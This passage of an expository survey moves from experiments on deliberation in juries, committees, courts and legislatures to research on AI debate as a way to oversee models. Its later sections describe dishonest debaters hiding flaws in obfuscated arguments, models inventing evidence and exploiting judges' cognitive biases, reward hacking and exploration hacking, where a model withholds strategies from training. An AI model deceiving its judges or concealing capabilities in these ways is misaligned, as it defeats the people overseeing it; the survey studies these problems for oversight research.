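Speaking never benefits a speaker if the listener can learn from failed arguments. If she can't, the result depends on the debate rule. If the speakers send their messages simultaneously, each does better by speaking, whether or not the other does. Both therefore speak and earn 50 each, although they would have earned 75 each by keeping quiet. If they take turns and can always reply, both keep quiet, because when one makes an argument, the other will reply with the opposite one. The listener then chooses 5 and earns 75 instead of the 100 she would have earned from a debate.

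The subjects' behaviour broadly fitted these predictions. Many speakers kept quiet under either rule when listeners could learn from unpersuasive arguments, but the rule affected speakers' willingness to argue when listeners couldn't. An unlimited right of reply can thus discourage debate, whereas the right to reopen debate encouraged it in the tax example because each vote on the tax rate removes an option, which eventually gives one speaker a reason to speak.

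*Cognition and Strategy* (Dickson, Hafer and Landa 2007) reports an earlier experiment in which people differed in how well they understood the strategic implications of information. Some drew no conclusion from an argument that failed to persuade them, and didn't expect others to draw one either. As speakers, these people argued too much.

These experiments test what speakers do when they know how persuasion works. They can't show that real persuasion works this way, because the computer determined in advance which argument would succeed with each listener.

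### Whether arguments change values or reveal them

In Hafer and Landa's model, a listener may leave a debate wanting a different policy even though she has learned nothing about what the policies would do. Her values stay the same, though critics who say that deliberation changes people's values could cite her as an example. The arguments that would convince her are fixed from the start, and in the debate she only finds out which ones they are.

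On this view, people can disagree because they have different values, hold different beliefs about the world, or are mistaken about what they themselves want. Two people who have shared all their facts and still disagree might therefore come to agree after hearing more arguments, without either acquiring a new value.

There is a good case for describing persuasion as Hafer and Landa's model does. It offers an explanation of why some arguments succeed and others fail, which a theory in which arguments simply replace people's values would still need. It also makes testable predictions. The speaker's motives shouldn't affect whether an argument convinces, a failed argument should push listeners away from the speaker's position, and people who have heard all the arguments should reach the same view whatever order they heard them in. In the model, debate can also improve a person's judgement,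 in the sense that she ends up closer to the policy that suits her own convictions.

Nobody can observe a latent reason before an argument activates it, so whenever an argument succeeds, a defender of fixed values can say that the listener had the reason all along. To test this claim, researchers need an independent measure of the listener's convictions.

*The Limits of Deliberative Discussion* describes an experiment within a large opinion survey in France that used people's general ideology to test whether arguments help them discover their own views. If they do, more people should end up favouring policies that fit their ideology. That proportion did not rise, and arguments led at least as many people to positions that conflicted with their ideology as to positions that matched it.

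A person's general ideology is a crude guide to her reasons, and she might discover through debate that she is less left-wing than she had thought. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that arguments reliably show people what they already believe. The result doesn't show that people's values changed, since an argument can also confuse people or sway them only briefly. Stronger evidence would come from presenting the same arguments to different people in different orders and tracking their views for some time. If the order had a lasting effect on which policy they favoured, a fixed set of reasons could not by itself explain it.

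## Experiments and court data on committees that talk before voting

In the models, committee members who want different decisions often have a reason to lie before the vote. Most laboratory subjects in that position tell the truth, even when a lie would earn them more money. Courts and legislatures are harder to study because nobody can observe the same committee deciding the same case both with and without discussion.

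### Juries whose members want the same thing

Later experiments follow the design of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), by Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey. The experimenters picked one of two jars, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue. Each subject privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen jar, and the jury then voted on which jar it was. The experimenters varied the size of the jury (three or six), the voting rule (majority or unanimity) and whether a straw poll came before the vote.

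All the members of a jury had the same interests, so nobody had a reason to lie in the poll, and the theory predicts complete honesty. But according to Le Quement and Marcin, subjects gave false answers about 5 per cent of the time and were sceptical of what the others reported.

The juries convicted innocent defendants less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the ranking in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 12-juror example. But for a jury of three, their model gives the same ranking as the experiment. If signals are right 70 per cent of the time and jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, strategic jurors convict an innocent defendant 14 per cent of the time under unanimity and 22 per cent under majority rule. With six jurors and a majority of four, the rates are 19 per cent under unanimity and 7 per cent under majority rule. The finding is therefore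 evidence against the model only for the larger juries.

### Free discussion among people with private interests

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, gave some groups common interests and others conflicting ones. Groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Some could discuss the decision first in a free-form chat, while others had to vote without talking. Members knew what they would earn from each decision, but not what the others would earn.

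Without discussion, the voting rules led to significantly different decisions, in the directions the theory predicts. Discussion made these differences significantly smaller and improved decisions under every rule. Most subjects told the others their signals and then voted for the alternative that more of the reported signals supported, even though their interests might conflict.

When everyone votes for the option that most of the reports favor, the vote is unanimous and the voting rule makes no difference. Gerardi and Yariv had proved only that most rules make the same outcomes *possible* once people can talk. In the experiment, groups under different rules also tended to reach similar outcomes.

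It is less clear why they did so. The experimenters' payments fixed each person's interests, so the discussion can't have changed what she stood to gain. Goeree and Yariv observed that groups chose roughly what would maximise their members' total earnings, given all the evidence the members had seen. People who cared about one another's earnings would do this, but so might people who went along with most of the evidence.

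Two features of the design also made honesty easier. Members didn't know one another's interests, and Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed that this uncertainty can remove the reason to lie under majority rule. Members also talked freely, which may create some fellow feeling that a straw poll alone would not.

### Known interests and a simple poll

Le Quement and Marcin removed both features. They put 384 students at the University of Bonn into committees of three, which chose between a red and a blue jar by majority vote. A member biased to red earned 160 tokens if the committee correctly chose red, 40 if it correctly chose blue, and 10 if it was wrong. For a member biased to blue, the first two amounts were reversed. Each signal was right 70 per cent of the time.

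Under these payments, members with opposite biases disagree whenever the three signals are split, which happens 63 per cent of the time. If only one signal is red, the jar is red with probability 0.3. A member biased to red can then expect 55 tokens if the committee chooses red and only 31 if it chooses blue, so she should want red. A member biased to blue should likewise want blue even if only one signal is blue.

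In half the committees, all three members had the same bias. In the other half, one member had the opposite bias from the other two. Everyone knew the biases. Half the committees of each kind held a simultaneous straw poll in which members could only answer "red" or "blue". The rest saw all three signals on the screen, and their votes show how people would vote if everybody were honest. Each student played 20 rounds, with new partners each time.

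In the equilibrium that Le Quement and Marcin consider for the mixed committees, the member whose preferences differ from the other two's babbles, and the others ignore her. The table shows how often people actually gave a false answer.

| Member | False answers after a signal against her bias | False answers after a signal for her bias |
|---|---|---|
| in the minority of a mixed committee | 21.9% | 1.0% |
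| in the majority of a mixed committee | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| in a committee with one shared bias | 10.2% | 0.7% |

Members in the minority almost never lied when their signal suited them, and lied about a fifth of the time when it didn't. For their answers to carry no information, they would have had to lie almost every time it didn't. They did lie significantly more than members of committees with a shared bias, which is consistent with the direction of Coughlan's argument. The difference between minority and majority members was only marginally significant.

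The other two members also listened. Suppose one of them had a signal against her bias, and only one colleague reported a signal for it. In equilibrium she should vote for her own colour every time if the report came from the member who shared her bias, and never if it came from the member who didn't. She actually did so 19 per cent of the time in the first case and 22 per cent in the second. Trusting the minority member makes some sense here, because he was reporting a signal against his own bias.

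Dishonesty therefore did little damage. Members of mixed committees earned an average of 75.7 tokens a round with the poll, compared with 79.9 when they could see every signal.

In the committees that saw every signal, a member whose colour had only one signal in its favour voted for that colour about 35 per cent of the time, although it was always the better choice for her. The rest of the time she voted with the evidence. Members with opposite interests and the same facts thus usually agreed in cases where their payments gave them reason to disagree. The disagreement left after full sharing therefore understates the conflict of interest that the experimenters had built in.

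### Judges who always talk

Panels of judges in the US courts of appeals can talk before they vote, so there are no silent panels to compare them with. Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2018), in *Can Words Get in the Way?*, use a model to make the comparison. They assume that judges have private information about a case, communicate, and then vote strategically. They use the votes to estimate what biases and quality of information the judges could have had, and then calculate how often the same judges would have made mistakes if they had voted without communicating. The data are criminal appeals, about 82 per cent of which involve prosecutions under federal law.

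The estimates form a range because different combinations of biases and information could have produced the same votes, and because the model has several equilibria. Within this range, talking can help if the judges tend to disagree beforehand or have imprecise information. Otherwise it makes the court less effective. An earlier working paper by the same three researchers, *Words Get in the Way*, reported less favorable results for talking. For most of the courts consistent with its estimates, talking produced a small gain in the best case and large losses in the worst.

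Babbling is always an equilibrium, so talk can do harm only by adding equilibria in which the judges coordinate on worse decisions. Talk may also have little room to improve decisions. If three judges are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a silent majority vote will be right 97 per cent of the time.

This method avoids the problem that panels that choose to deliberate may differ from those that don't. But the court that votes without deliberating exists only in the model, so the answer depends on whether the model describes judges correctly. Kim's *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals* gives a reason to doubt that it does. Kim studied *panel effects*, the tendency of judges to vote differently depending on who sits with them, in sex discrimination cases. On ideologically mixed panels, judges' votes also depended on how the preferences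 of the whole circuit (the regional court from which the panel is drawn) compared with their own. A judge who sides with her two colleagues may therefore be doing so only partly because of what they told her.

### State legislators and a lottery for bills

Researchers can sometimes control what information each legislator hears. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) explains that this matters because party leaders and committees otherwise decide when to share what they know, and legislators decide when to signal their position to colleagues. If members support the bills they have discussed, the discussion may have persuaded them, or somebody may have chosen to discuss bills that were already popular.

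Zelizer therefore held a lottery to choose which bills a caucus would discuss, from a list of those its members were willing to present and defend. He did this in two successive years with a bipartisan caucus of new members in an American state legislature. He then compared how many legislators cosponsored the selected bills and the others. He published the results in *Talking Shops* (2022), and Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs reproduced them from his data in *Talking* (2023). The table gives the estimated effect of choosing a bill for discussion, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

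| Legislators | Sponsor from the other party | Sponsor from their own party | All bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| attended the meetings | 5.9 (2.9) | 4.2 (3.9) | 4.9 (3.0) |
| did not attend | 0.4 (1.2) | 2.2 (1.9) | 1.5 (1.5) |
| all | 1.3 (1.4) | 2.5 (2.1) | 2.0 (1.6) |

Discussion seems to have persuaded some attendees, including members of the other party. The estimates are imprecise, and only those for all attendees and for attendees from the other party are statistically significant, on a one-sided test. Lee-Whiting and colleagues found similar or stronger effects when they analysed the data in several other ways. The bills selected for discussion were no more likely to pass and received no more amendments. This is unsurprising, because a 2-point increase among the 137 legislators in the data means two or three extra cosponsors per bill.

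The lottery separates the effect of discussion from the choice of bills, but only 29 legislators in the data attended, and colleagues who stayed away might have reacted differently. Members also offered only bills they were willing to defend in front of the others. The models predict that a member will conceal information that would turn her colleagues against her, and a sponsor with such information about a bill could leave that bill off the list.

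The meetings were also not pure cheap talk, because a sponsor who misdescribed a bill would risk her reputation with people she had to work with, and they could read the text. Some listeners gave their support even though they knew she wanted it. They may have learned something or been returning a favour. Zelizer favours the first explanation. Across his three studies, information increased support on average, apparently by reducing uncertainty, and it had the most influence on bills that legislators were already ideologically inclined to support. People with fixed preferences over outcomes would behave this way if they had been unsure what a bill would do.

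His other experiments used briefings, which involve less mutual obligation than a colleague's appeal. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer described meeting about 75 legislators in an unnamed Southern state on behalf of a caucus and briefing them on randomly chosen bills. The briefings also raised support. When legislators received both a briefing and a cue from a colleague, support rose by more than the two separate effects combined.

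### Why people are more honest than the theory predicts

The simplest explanation of honesty in the laboratory is that people dislike lying. Le Quement and Marcin tested their subjects for this separately, after the main experiment. The results did little to predict who lied in the committees, but among people who lied at least once, the results were strongly related to how often they lied.

Concern for other members' earnings explains the votes no better. Members who cared about everyone's total earnings would follow the majority of the signals in a mixed committee. If all three members shared a bias, they would choose their own colour on a single favourable signal, since that would pay all of them more. But when the signals were public, subjects voted for their own colour on a single favourable signal equally often in both kinds of committee. About 70 per cent of subjects also followed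 the majority of the signals when each decided alone and the choice didn't affect anyone else's earnings.

Le Quement and Marcin conclude that most subjects didn't think strategically. They told the truth and followed whichever colour had more signals, while a minority expected this and exploited it. About 18 per cent of subjects lied at least half the time after a signal against their bias, and they were also much more likely to vote in their own financial interest. In mixed committees, the 11 subjects who regularly lied both when in the majority and when in the minority voted for their own colour on a single favourable signal 67 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the 66 who did not regularly lie in either position. The groups are small, and Le Quement and Marcin present the comparison as exploratory.

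The same account explains why members lied in committees with a shared bias, where honesty should have been easy. If the other two members will vote with the majority of the signals even when that costs all three of them money, a member can help everyone by misreporting her own signal.

Breitmoser and Valasek (2023) studied a different kind of conflict in *Why Do Committees Work?* and reached a different conclusion. Their 186 subjects in Berlin, again in committees of three, received signals that were right 60 per cent of the time. Each member earned 40 cents if the committee chose the right colour, plus 10 cents if she herself voted red, whatever the committee decided. In other sessions the amounts were 35 and 15 cents. Each member therefore wanted the committee to be right, but under majority rule she preferred to leave voting blue to the others. Under unanimity, blue won only if all three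 voted for it. If they still disagreed after three attempts, the computer recorded a red vote for everyone.

| Voting rule and bonus | Blue signals reported as red: equilibrium, actual | Decisions that matched most of the signals: equilibrium, actual |
|---|---|---|
| majority, 10 cents | 56%, 16% | 62%, 68% |
| majority, 15 cents | 50%, 13% | 50%, 67% |
| unanimity, 10 cents | 50%, 14% | 64%, 78% |
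| unanimity, 15 cents | 50%, 14% | 64%, 73% |

People were again far more honest than in equilibrium, and their committees made better decisions. Under majority rule, voting red had the higher expected payoff in every situation members faced, because one vote seldom changed the result and the bonus for voting red was certain. With a 15-cent bonus, for example, a member who had seen a blue ball, said so, and heard both colleagues report blue could expect about 28 cents from voting red and 21 from voting blue. Yet 69 per cent of people in this position voted blue.

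A dislike of lying can't explain that, because no one has to lie to vote red. Shallow reasoning doesn't explain it well either. People who expected the others to answer at random would have ignored their reports, but these subjects judged quite accurately how honest the others were. Breitmoser and Valasek argue that people overreact to evidence. Their subjects reported their signals as if they believed the signals were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Someone that confident would think that a lie, or a vote against the evidence, would probably lead the committee to the wrong colour. A model of rational players who make random mistakes accounts for around 40 per cent of the behaviour, and allowing for overreaction raises this to 87 per cent.

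The good fit isn't conclusive, since someone who likes to vote for the answer she thinks is right would also give up the bonus. Both experiments suggest that honesty isn't the only behavior to explain, because subjects departed from their financial interests when they voted as well as when they talked. Many seem to have treated the task as a puzzle with a right answer and given little weight to the interests the experimenters had assigned them.

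The small sums may have encouraged this. In Bonn, a lie after an unfavourable signal raised earnings by about 12 tokens, or 8 cents. Such signals came up in about half the rounds, so a student who lied every time would have gained roughly 80 cents in a session where average earnings were 10.50 euros. The incentive was larger in Berlin, where voting red in all 50 rounds earned 5 or 7.50 euros in bonuses and average earnings were about 20 euros. Practice made little difference in Berlin, while lying became slightly more common over the 20 rounds in Bonn.

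Neither experiment varied only the stakes, so they can't show how honest people would be if more depended on the vote. Larger payments would be one test, but money may still be a poor substitute for a strongly held moral belief. A juror who is horrified by the thought of jailing an innocent person has a bias that matters to her outside the courtroom, and she may be more willing to lie because of it than a student is to lie for 8 cents.

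## What the models say about AI debate

Developers often train AI models by having people rate their answers, which works badly once the answers are too complicated for people to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate* as a remedy. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so models trained this way would learn to give true answers.

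AI debate is a hearing, since the debaters have no vote. A debater arguing for "yes" wants that verdict whatever the truth is, unlike the minister's engineer, who wants to spend more when the barrier needs more. The debaters' interests are exactly opposed, because one wins whenever the other loses. Battaglini's method of asking each adviser a different question can't help, because a yes-or-no verdict has only one dimension.

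### Debate without checking

Suppose two debaters, one arguing "yes" and the other "no", both know the right answer, and the judge can't check anything they say. The judge has some rule, however clever, for turning their statements into a verdict. Each debater only wants to win and can make the same statements whether the answer is yes or no, so they are playing the same game in both cases. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the "yes" debater's chance of winning under best play is a fixed number, v, whether it is right or wrong. The verdict therefore gives the judge no information about the right answer.

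If the judge starts out 60 per cent sure that the answer is yes, he is right with probability 0.6v + 0.4(1 − v). This is at most 0.6, which he could achieve by saying yes without listening. Committing to a rule in advance doesn't help him, because the argument covers every rule.

The argument requires both debaters to know the answer. Suppose each holds half the evidence, a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the answer is yes if the two match. Neither then knows who is right. If the judge believes them both, each wins half the time whatever it says, so neither gains by lying and the judge gets the right answer. But two copies of the same model usually know the same things, so they are unlikely to be in this situation.

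In a related result, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that competitive debate guarantees a judge only what he could achieve by ignoring the transcript. The judge sees each debater's initial answer and reasoning before the debate, then answers a yes-or-no question. Because he can always ignore the debate, with the best rule he makes no more errors than he would without it. In the worst case he also makes no fewer, because there is a babbling equilibrium.

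The proof assumes that the judge follows Bayes' rule, that the debaters care only about the verdict and lose nothing by talking, and that no message counts as infinitely strong evidence. It also assumes that the debaters settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the judge. Better equilibria may exist if the debaters know different things or can't make every claim equally well. Chen, Niu and colleagues accept that some experiments have found competitive debate informative.

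Since every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, we learn little about competition in particular from this result. Chen, Niu and colleagues also rank competitive debate below a collaborative kind, in which each debater wants to tell the judge something new about the truth. But they compare the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate. They also assume that the collaborative debaters want to be informative, and a trainer who could reliably reward that would need debate much less.

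### Following a false claim to a checkable step

Most proposals for AI debate avoid this problem by letting the judge check something small. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program, which the judge doesn't have time to review in full. A second model reviews the change and disputes one part of each claim, and the first model then has to defend that part.

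| The author claims that | The reviewer replies that |
|---|---|
| the whole change works | one function returns the wrong value for a certain input |
| every step of that function is correct for that input | one step relies on a library function that behaves differently |
| the library function does what its documentation says | the documentation describes a different version from the one in use |

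The judge looks up which version is in use and names the winner, without having read the rest of the code.

Each claim rests on several others, so the claims form a tree, and the debate follows one branch of it. If a claim is false, at least one of the claims supporting it must be false too. A reviewer who can recognise the false one at each level will reach a false claim that the judge can check. If the original claim is true and the author defends it correctly, every branch ends in a true claim and the author wins. Because the last step depends on a fact, the game is no longer the same whether the original claim is true or false. As in Glazer and Rubinstein's example of a debater who names three facts, the opponent's ability to refute a claim makes it credible.

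The judge may have very little work to do. If the debaters split a calculation of 1,024 steps in half and keep halving the disputed part, they reach a single step after ten rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the transcript he must inspect, and finds that a few can be enough even for complex problems.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that two debaters with unlimited computing power could help a limited judge answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only after an impossibly long time. In their protocol, the second debater must be able to tell which of the first debater's claims is false. That may be far harder than making the claims, and real models have limited computing power.

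### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this limit by breaking an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can find the false one. This is called an *obfuscated argument*, and the problem had come up in experiments with human debaters.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which both debaters know that a claim is false but neither can show the judge where the error is. Alice, the first debater, claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that she is wrong, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob, the second debater, knows that she is lying but not about which range. If only one of her ten claims is false, he has a one in ten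 chance of choosing it. She then divides the chosen range into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that he has chosen the false claim every time is one in a million.

In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, instead of having to find the flaw himself. Alice then chooses a claim to examine further and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns more the further off his estimate was.

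In the example, Bob can give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. The range Alice chooses probably contains none, so his estimate of 90 per cent is only 10 percentage points too low. If she divides it into ten again, his error falls to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither she nor Bob can find.

An honest Alice can win if she knows whether each part of her argument is true and if the argument is *stable*, meaning that when each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

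If Alice is dishonest, Bob can win on average, even if her argument is unstable. He needs somewhat more computing power than she does, and the amount grows very quickly with the number of parts into which she divides each claim. The price of this protection is that a correct argument can lose if Alice has no stable way to present it. (The original theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the 2026 version corrects.)

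### Making fragile arguments lose

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations with a simpler protocol in which Bob doesn't have to estimate anything.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical method. She lists the ones she says do, and Bob picks one at random from her list for further debate. If she lists 66 papers but the true number is no more than 49, at least 17 of her entries are false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of them. If she lists only 50, a single false entry could make her conclusion wrong, and his chance of picking a false entry may be as low as one in 50.

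The protocol doesn't allow Alice to use the second kind of argument. Everybody agrees in advance on how the parts of a claim combine, here by majority, and on a limit to how fragile an argument may be. If Alice exceeds the limit, she loses immediately, even if her claim is true. The measure of fragility is *fractional block sensitivity* (ρ). If Alice's conclusion is false, the best chance Bob can guarantee himself of picking a false part is 1/ρ. He can achieve this using only the structure of the argument, without knowing which parts are false, so Alice gains nothing by making those parts hard to check.

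If the papers' own claims also need debating, the process continues to the next level. With ρ at 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of following a lie to a step the judge can check. Repeating the debate 293 times raises his chance of catching Alice at least once to 99 per cent. A full check would cover about 970,000 claims (99 × 99 × 99). If ρ were 50, Bob would need about 576,000 repetitions for the same chance.

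Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. If Alice's claim is true and she has a sturdy enough argument for it, she wins by answering every part correctly. If her claim is false, Bob wins with very high probability by following the procedure enough times. This holds for each question separately. The Crawford–Sobel adviser never has a dominant strategy, because how much she should exaggerate depends on what she thinks the minister will believe.

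Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. If an argument has d levels, each with a fragility of at least ρ, a protocol that is right with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments. With three levels, a ρ of 4 and 99 per cent accuracy, the minimum is 63. The bound counts the questions that Bob and the judge ask between them, and it applies even if Bob is honest and both of them can see Alice's whole argument.

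The proof assumes that all the questions at the last level are different. It also treats human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would answer is to ask. Other kinds of proof system do better by using the inner workings of what they query, but here that would require something like reading the program behind a person's judgment, which Li and colleagues think is implausible.

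### Choosing the rule that names the winner

Sometimes a judge can verify every argument he hears but has no time to hear them all. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask what rule for choosing the winner he should announce beforehand. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of the 40 past rises, 32 support one side and 8 the other, and he thinks either side is equally likely to have the 32. Two economists know all the cases, and each wants to win. He has time to check four examples from each.

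Both economists can find four genuine examples, so the politician learns nothing from the examples themselves. But the economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 sets of four, while the other has only 70. The politician can use this difference by randomly ranking all possible sets, publishing the ranking and promising to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The better-supported economist wins unless one of the other's 70 sets ranks above all of her 35,960, so the politician will be right about 99.8 per cent of the time. If he asked for one example from each, the same method would be right only 80 per cent of the time.

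When the economists also know each other's cases, another rule does better still and is right at least 99.99 per cent of the time. The politician marks about 0.45 per cent of the possible sets at random and announces that a marked set beats an unmarked one. For every pair of marked sets, he also decides at random in advance which would win. The better-supported economist has about 162 marked sets on average, and the other usually has none. Even if the other has one or two, the better-supported economist can nearly always find a set that beats them.

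Unlike in pure cheap talk, the side with more evidence has more to choose from, and a deliberately arbitrary rule makes this advantage a sign of who is right. But the method measures only how many arguments each side has, so a false conclusion would win if it had more genuine examples in its favour.

The politician must also be able to commit to the rule and describe it. A complete table of results for the example would have about 65 million rows and as many columns. In general, even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large cases.

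### Experiments on judges' accuracy

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. This benefit had not appeared in tests where the gap was small or absent.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one of the statements, true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. The experiments with people produced 507 judgments.

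| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| one person | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| one person | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| several people, weighted vote | debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

All the changes under debate were statistically significant except the fall for Claude Sonnet 4. Consultancy brought no improvement, as cheap-talk theory predicts when an adviser argues equally hard for either statement. Debate was clearly better at correcting mistakes, but about half of the people started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, and guessing would have been right half the time. An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is an improvement on those beliefs but still a poor basis for supervising anything important.

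The model judges started with much higher accuracy, and most of them gained much less from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such uneven results. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic is free to agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They measured how well the judge distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones in five combinations of models. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three combinations and made no difference in the other two.

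In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge became much less likely to check the solution once the critic had spoken. It summarised the objection as testimony instead of testing it. This fits the theory well, because an objection that the judge doesn't test is only cheap talk. But with only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of these conditions from those of the models' general ability.

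In these tests, a single critique also did about as well as a debate with rebuttals. The mathematical protocols depend on several rounds to narrow down a dispute, but here the judge could already see the whole problem and solution, so it may have needed only a specific objection.

Most of these experiments used debate to judge answers from models that had not been trained for it. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gave the first evidence that training by debate leads to less *reward hacking* than ordinary training on another model's ratings. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They also cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

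### Judges who can be misled

Real judges don't always follow Bayes' rule, so a debate can leave them worse off than no debate. Chen, Niu and colleagues asked pairs of models, most of them fairly old, to find errors in GPT-4's answers. They scored the results out of 100, with more weight on catching errors than on avoiding false alarms. In all six pairings, competitive debate scored 2 to 57 points lower than the better of the two models working alone.

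The worst result came from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which scored 82 and 74 alone but only 25 after a competitive debate judged by GPT-4o-mini. The debaters often invented evidence or exaggerated their confidence. When instructed to collaborate, the pair scored 82, the same as the better model alone. However, the judge was the same model as one of the debaters, whereas the original debate proposal is meant for judges weaker than both debaters.

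People can also be swayed by arguments that exploit their biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater exploited a common bias in human reasoning, and judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with that debater in only 2 of 8 cases, which is promising, but the sample is very small. Noticing the bias didn't seem to help, since 8 of the 13 judges whose comments alluded to it still sided with the debater who exploited it.

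Such errors matter more than random mistakes, because training can teach debaters to look for them. The protocols of Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. reduce a large question to small ones but treat the judge's answers to those as correct. A debater who knew which small questions the judge always gets wrong could try to end every debate on one of them.

The weighted vote in the experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests that several human judges might do better than one. But no method of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy. When panels of similar models discussed a case, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did, even though the correct minorities had been more confident. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

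### Debaters who want more than to win

The cheap-talk argument assumes that a debater can argue just as well for a false answer as for a true one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked four models 145 moral and other subjective questions, wording each one several ways, and counted a consistent answer as a belief. The models then debated the questions in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

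All four AI models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. If this holds generally, and if their beliefs are usually true, debate has an advantage that the pure cheap-talk model leaves out. But when another AI model compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated arguments that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

One possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side in about 85 per cent of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing, so its own view probably mattered a great deal. A debater defending a belief common to most models would then win more often without arguing any better. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the winners were right. Skill mattered too, since OpenAI's o3 won over 70 per cent of its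 debates when the debaters spoke simultaneously and each argued both sides. When they took turns speaking, the judge favoured whoever spoke second.

Before some debates, the models read a description of a judge who would disagree with them, then chose which side to argue. They often chose the judge's side over their own, but rarely did so without such a description. A debater that can choose its side may therefore reinforce what the judge already thinks.

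A debater might also have aims that conflict with winning. Buhl and colleagues discuss *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy because it doesn't want training to reinforce that strategy. For example, a debater might withhold a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. They say nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. If both debaters are copies of the same model, they may want to hide the same thing. Competition between them would then help no more than adding a second contractor who hides the same surveys as the first.

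### Questions with no checkable last step

Buhl and colleagues limit their argument for debate to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding questions that involve value judgments. The mathematical protocols don't explicitly exclude these questions, but they assume that a person's answer to the last question in a debate is correct. That assumption is reasonable when the question is which version of a library is in use. But two careful judges may disagree about whether a small loss of privacy matters more than a small gain in safety, and the same debate would then have different winners.

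The protocol of Li and colleagues also requires everyone to agree in advance on how the parts of a claim combine, and people with different values often disagree about that. Suppose the claim is that a reform would make society better. Three groups of equal size now have welfare levels of 2, 5 and 8, and the reform would change these to 1, 8 and 9. Debaters could defend each figure down to a step that the judge can check. A utilitarian would add up the figures and approve the reform, because the total rises from 15 to 18. A follower of Rawls would reject it, because the worst-off group falls from 2 to 1. Debate could settle every fact for both of them, and they would still disagree about the reform.

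The debaters could argue about the rule itself. If Hafer and Landa are right that arguments can help people discover what they already believe, a judge might learn something from such a debate. But if he changed his mind, the people training the models would have no fact they could use to check whether he had discovered something he already believed or a skilful debater had talked him into a new belief.

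## Learning values from advisers with interests of their own

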